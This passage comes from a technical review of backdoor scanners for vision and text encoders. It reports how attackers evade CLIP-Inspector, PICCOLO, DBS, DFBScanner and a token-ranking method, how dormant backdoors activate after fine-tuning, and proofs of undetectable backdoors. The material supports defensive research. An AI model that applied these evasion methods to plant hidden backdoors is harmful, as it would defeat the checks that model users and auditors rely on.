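Trigger inversion improves a candidate trigger step by step, so it depends on inputs close to the real trigger having some of the same effect. Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on a version of BadCLIP in which only the exact trigger is supposed to work. This version's average ASR was 64%, compared with 98% for the original attack. On classes that were not in the training data, the ASR fell from 96.7% to 48.0%.

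Jindal and colleagues report that CLIP-Inspector still found the backdoor in eight of the ten models, compared with nine for the original attack. It missed the satellite-image model because its score was 1.66, below the threshold of 2. They also count the action-recognition model as a miss, because the recovered perturbation worked on only 31% of images and they require at least 50%. By the same rule, the texture model, at 32%, should also be a miss, which leaves seven detections. Counting by score alone gives nine.

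The attacker did not fully succeed in making the trigger exact. On average, the perturbations the scanner recovered worked on 70% of its images, while the attacker's own trigger worked on 64% of images from the training classes. For the ImageNet model, the figures were 99% and 72%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of images differ, but the models clearly still responded to patterns other than the attacker's.

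Jindal and colleagues argue that any adaptation that reduces detection would inevitably harm the attack. Their experiment supports this for one adaptation of one attack at one strength, but it doesn't rule out a better adaptation.

An attacker can also make a backdoor harder to detect without targeting a particular scanner. Yan and colleagues trained backdoored RoBERTa-base classifiers more gently or more intensively than usual, then scanned them with PICCOLO, DBS and the meta-classifier that uses weight statistics. Across two datasets and three types of trigger, gentle and intensive training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons.

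Gentle and intensive training cause different problems for the scanner. In one example, the loss for the correct trigger was about 0.6 after ordinary training and 5.0 after gentle training. A scanner that accepts only triggers with a loss below 1 would reject the correct trigger even if it found it. After intensive training, the loss was low at the trigger itself, but the area around it gave the search almost no direction.

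Attackers evaded PICCOLO more effectively with gentle training, and evaded DBS and the meta-classifier more effectively with intensive training. On a hate speech dataset, intensive training reduced the meta-classifier's detection rate from 100% to 0% because it shifted the weight statistics away from those the meta-classifier had learned to recognise.

Using several scanners should help, because an attacker who evades one may not evade another. Yan and colleagues also suggest training meta-classifiers on models with a wider range of training settings. A large change in the weights could itself be a warning sign, but an honest developer might also train a model intensively. The experiment measured detection only on backdoored models, so it doesn't show how many intensively trained clean models a more sensitive scanner would flag.

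### Traces in the weights

DFBScanner relies on backdoors leaving unusual values in the classifier's final layer. Yu and colleagues tested two attacks meant to avoid leaving such values, training 240 backdoored image classifiers for each. One keeps the weights of different classes similar, and the other uses the final layer of a clean model and leaves it unchanged.

| Dataset | What the attacker does to the final layer | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged | Change in clean accuracy | Change in ASR |
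|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Keeps the classes similar | 65.0% | 6.1% | −1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Keeps the classes similar | 56.7% | 0% | −1.2 points | −2.2 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Leaves a clean layer unchanged | 11.7% | 6.1% | −2.7 points | −9.4 points |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Leaves a clean layer unchanged | 2.5% | 0% | −2.3 points | −7.9 points |

Without these measures, DFBScanner detected about 90% of backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 98% on GTSRB. With a clean final layer, its detection rate on CIFAR-10 was not much higher than its false-alarm rate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full knowledge can easily evade the scanner, although doing so somewhat lowers accuracy and ASR. They suggest examining earlier layers as well, but have not tested this.

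Khilar tested the token-ranking method against increasingly capable attackers. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. When the attacker avoided changing some of the layers the method reads, the method still succeeded in 12 of 14 because the remaining layers contained enough evidence.

The method failed on all 16 models in which the attacker had kept the backdoor out of every layer it normally reads and disguised the untouched layers. One kind of disguise destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, but another left the attack success rate at 100% in all eight. Reading more layers did not solve the problem, because false signals in some layers outweighed the real one. Khilar also tried adjusting for how noisy each layer was, but the method then found the trigger in only three of eight ordinary backdoored models, down from all eight.

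Another attacker trained the model specifically to lower the trigger's score. The method then failed for both triggers at all four strengths tested, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and clean accuracy didn't change. However, in each of these eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method reads. The method missed it only because it combines the results and returns the token with the highest score. Returning the top token from each place would give a user about ten candidates, including part of the trigger, but Khilar has not measured how often clean models would produce equally suspicious lists.

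Using the suspect encoder's weights to decide which layers to examine is also risky. Khilar tried three rules that did this. Attackers defeated two, and the third was close to failing. An attacker who controls the weights can steer any such rule towards harmless layers, so Khilar settled on a nearly fixed set. Most of the adaptive tests covered only a few triggers, so the exact counts are uncertain.

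### A backdoor that is inactive during the scan

A scanner that looks for abnormal behaviour can find only behaviour that the model already has. A dormant backdoor has almost no effect in the published encoder but can become active after the user fine-tunes the encoder on clean data.

In November 2026, *Poison-then-Hide* reported tests of several defences against such a backdoor. Most used a ResNet-50 that the user fine-tuned to recognise 45 types of scene in aerial and satellite images. The ASR was 0.01% in the published encoder and 87% after fine-tuning.

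DECREE flagged none of the five encoders, either before or after fine-tuning. Neural Cleanse flagged none before fine-tuning and one after, but the attacker's target was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious. Neither scanner flagged any of ten clean models.

Dormancy can explain why the scanners failed before fine-tuning, but not why they failed afterwards, when the backdoor was active. The trigger was a faint pattern across the whole image, whereas both scanners search for small edits. A second scan after adaptation is therefore worthwhile only if the scanner can detect the type of trigger used.

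Attempts to remove the backdoor had only temporary success:

| Repair | When the defender applied it | ASR after repair | ASR after further clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Before the user's fine-tuning | 0.2% | 60% |
| Fine-pruning | After the user's fine-tuning | 20% | 48% |
| MIMIC with a trusted encoder | Before | 0.3% | 20% |
| MIMIC with a trusted encoder | After | 0.3% | 7% |
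| MIMIC with a pruned encoder | Before | 3.8% | 47% |
| MIMIC with a pruned encoder | After | 2.9% | 25% |

The low figures for repairs made before fine-tuning are weak evidence that the repairs worked, because the backdoor was still dormant. Pruning the fine-tuned model weakened the attack but reduced accuracy from 93% to 62%. More fine-tuning restored the accuracy but also part of the backdoor.

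The MIMIC results may not apply to the original version of MIMIC, which trains a new network from random weights. This test apparently used a reference encoder as the teacher and the suspect encoder as the student. The student would then have started with the attacker's weights, which could explain the rebound. The best result also required a trusted encoder, which the user might have used instead of the suspect one.

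Two other defences did no better. MARTINI, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to resist it, reduced accuracy by 30 points and left the attack success rate above 99%. The input filter DeDe rejected 79% of clean images for ResNet-50 and 89% for CLIP.

CLIP-Inspector was the exception, flagging all five backdoored CLIP models. Its repair reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 2.15% while accuracy stayed at 95%. The repair was probably close to complete, because this ASR also counts images that belong to the target class. If the 45 classes are equally common, those images make up 2.2% of the total.

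These results aren't enough to rank the scanners. DECREE and Neural Cleanse were tested on ResNet-50 models, while CLIP-Inspector was tested only on CLIP models and needed changes to work on fully fine-tuned ones. CLIP-Inspector also looks for faint changes across the whole image, which suited this trigger. Each test used only five models, so even detecting all five is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 48%.

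The attack is limited because the attacker has to anticipate the user's task. When the user fine-tuned on a different collection of aerial images, the ASR was 94% for ResNet-50 and 61% for CLIP. But when the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the trigger changed the label to the attacker's target for only 0.04% of images. In a single test with LoRA on a ResNet-18, the ASR was 55%. *Poison-then-Hide* did not test prompt-tuning, so it is unclear whether training a prompt would activate the backdoor.

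### Backdoors that no scanner could detect

The experiments don't settle whether a better scanner could catch every backdoor. Khilar summarises several theoretical results showing that, at least under certain assumptions, no scanner can.

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, in some networks, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights. Every practical scanner would have an AUROC of about 0.5 for such backdoors. Trigger recovery would also fail, because anyone who recovered a trigger could test it and expose the backdoor.

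The proof covers two-layer networks with random features, where the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only what follows. It also assumes that two problems are too hard to solve efficiently: a continuous version of learning with errors (a problem used in cryptography) and sparse principal component analysis (which involves finding a hidden pattern in noisy data).

Two papers from 2026 extend the result. Choudhary and colleagues cover pretrained convolutional networks and vision transformers, again for scanners with limited computing power. For a class of deep feedforward networks, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa describe backdoors that even a scanner with unlimited computing power could not detect. Khilar's summary doesn't mention a similar proof for text encoders such as BERT.

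Other work asks how much a defender can achieve in general. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) give the defender's best possible confidence as

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

Here ε is the share of ordinary inputs on which the backdoored model may differ from the original. VC is the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns of answers a type of model can produce, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". If the VC dimension of BERT-base is about as large as its number of weights, 110 million, the formula guarantees a confidence above 1/2, the level of guessing, only when ε is below roughly one in 100 million. Detection may still work on BERT in practice, since a real attacker may leave clues that the worst case doesn't include.

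The proofs of undetectability assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, whereas the attacks tested on the scanners in this section create a backdoor through training. Kaneko (2026) argues that this difference is important because a defender with the weights can reconstruct any trigger pattern that a model can learn to recognise from poisoned examples. A pattern protected by cryptography would be too hard to learn, so an attacker could not install it by poisoning the training data.

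This argument is most reassuring when the attacker is an outsider who can only slip poisoned examples into someone else's training data. A malicious publisher can write any weights into an encoder before uploading it, and a contractor can do the same with a finished model. Detection rates measured on trained backdoors are little guide to what either could achieve. Even for trained backdoors, the argument shows only that reconstruction is possible, not that an existing scanner will succeed. In Khilar's eight models trained to lower the trigger's score, the evidence was still in the weights, but the scanner returned the wrong token.
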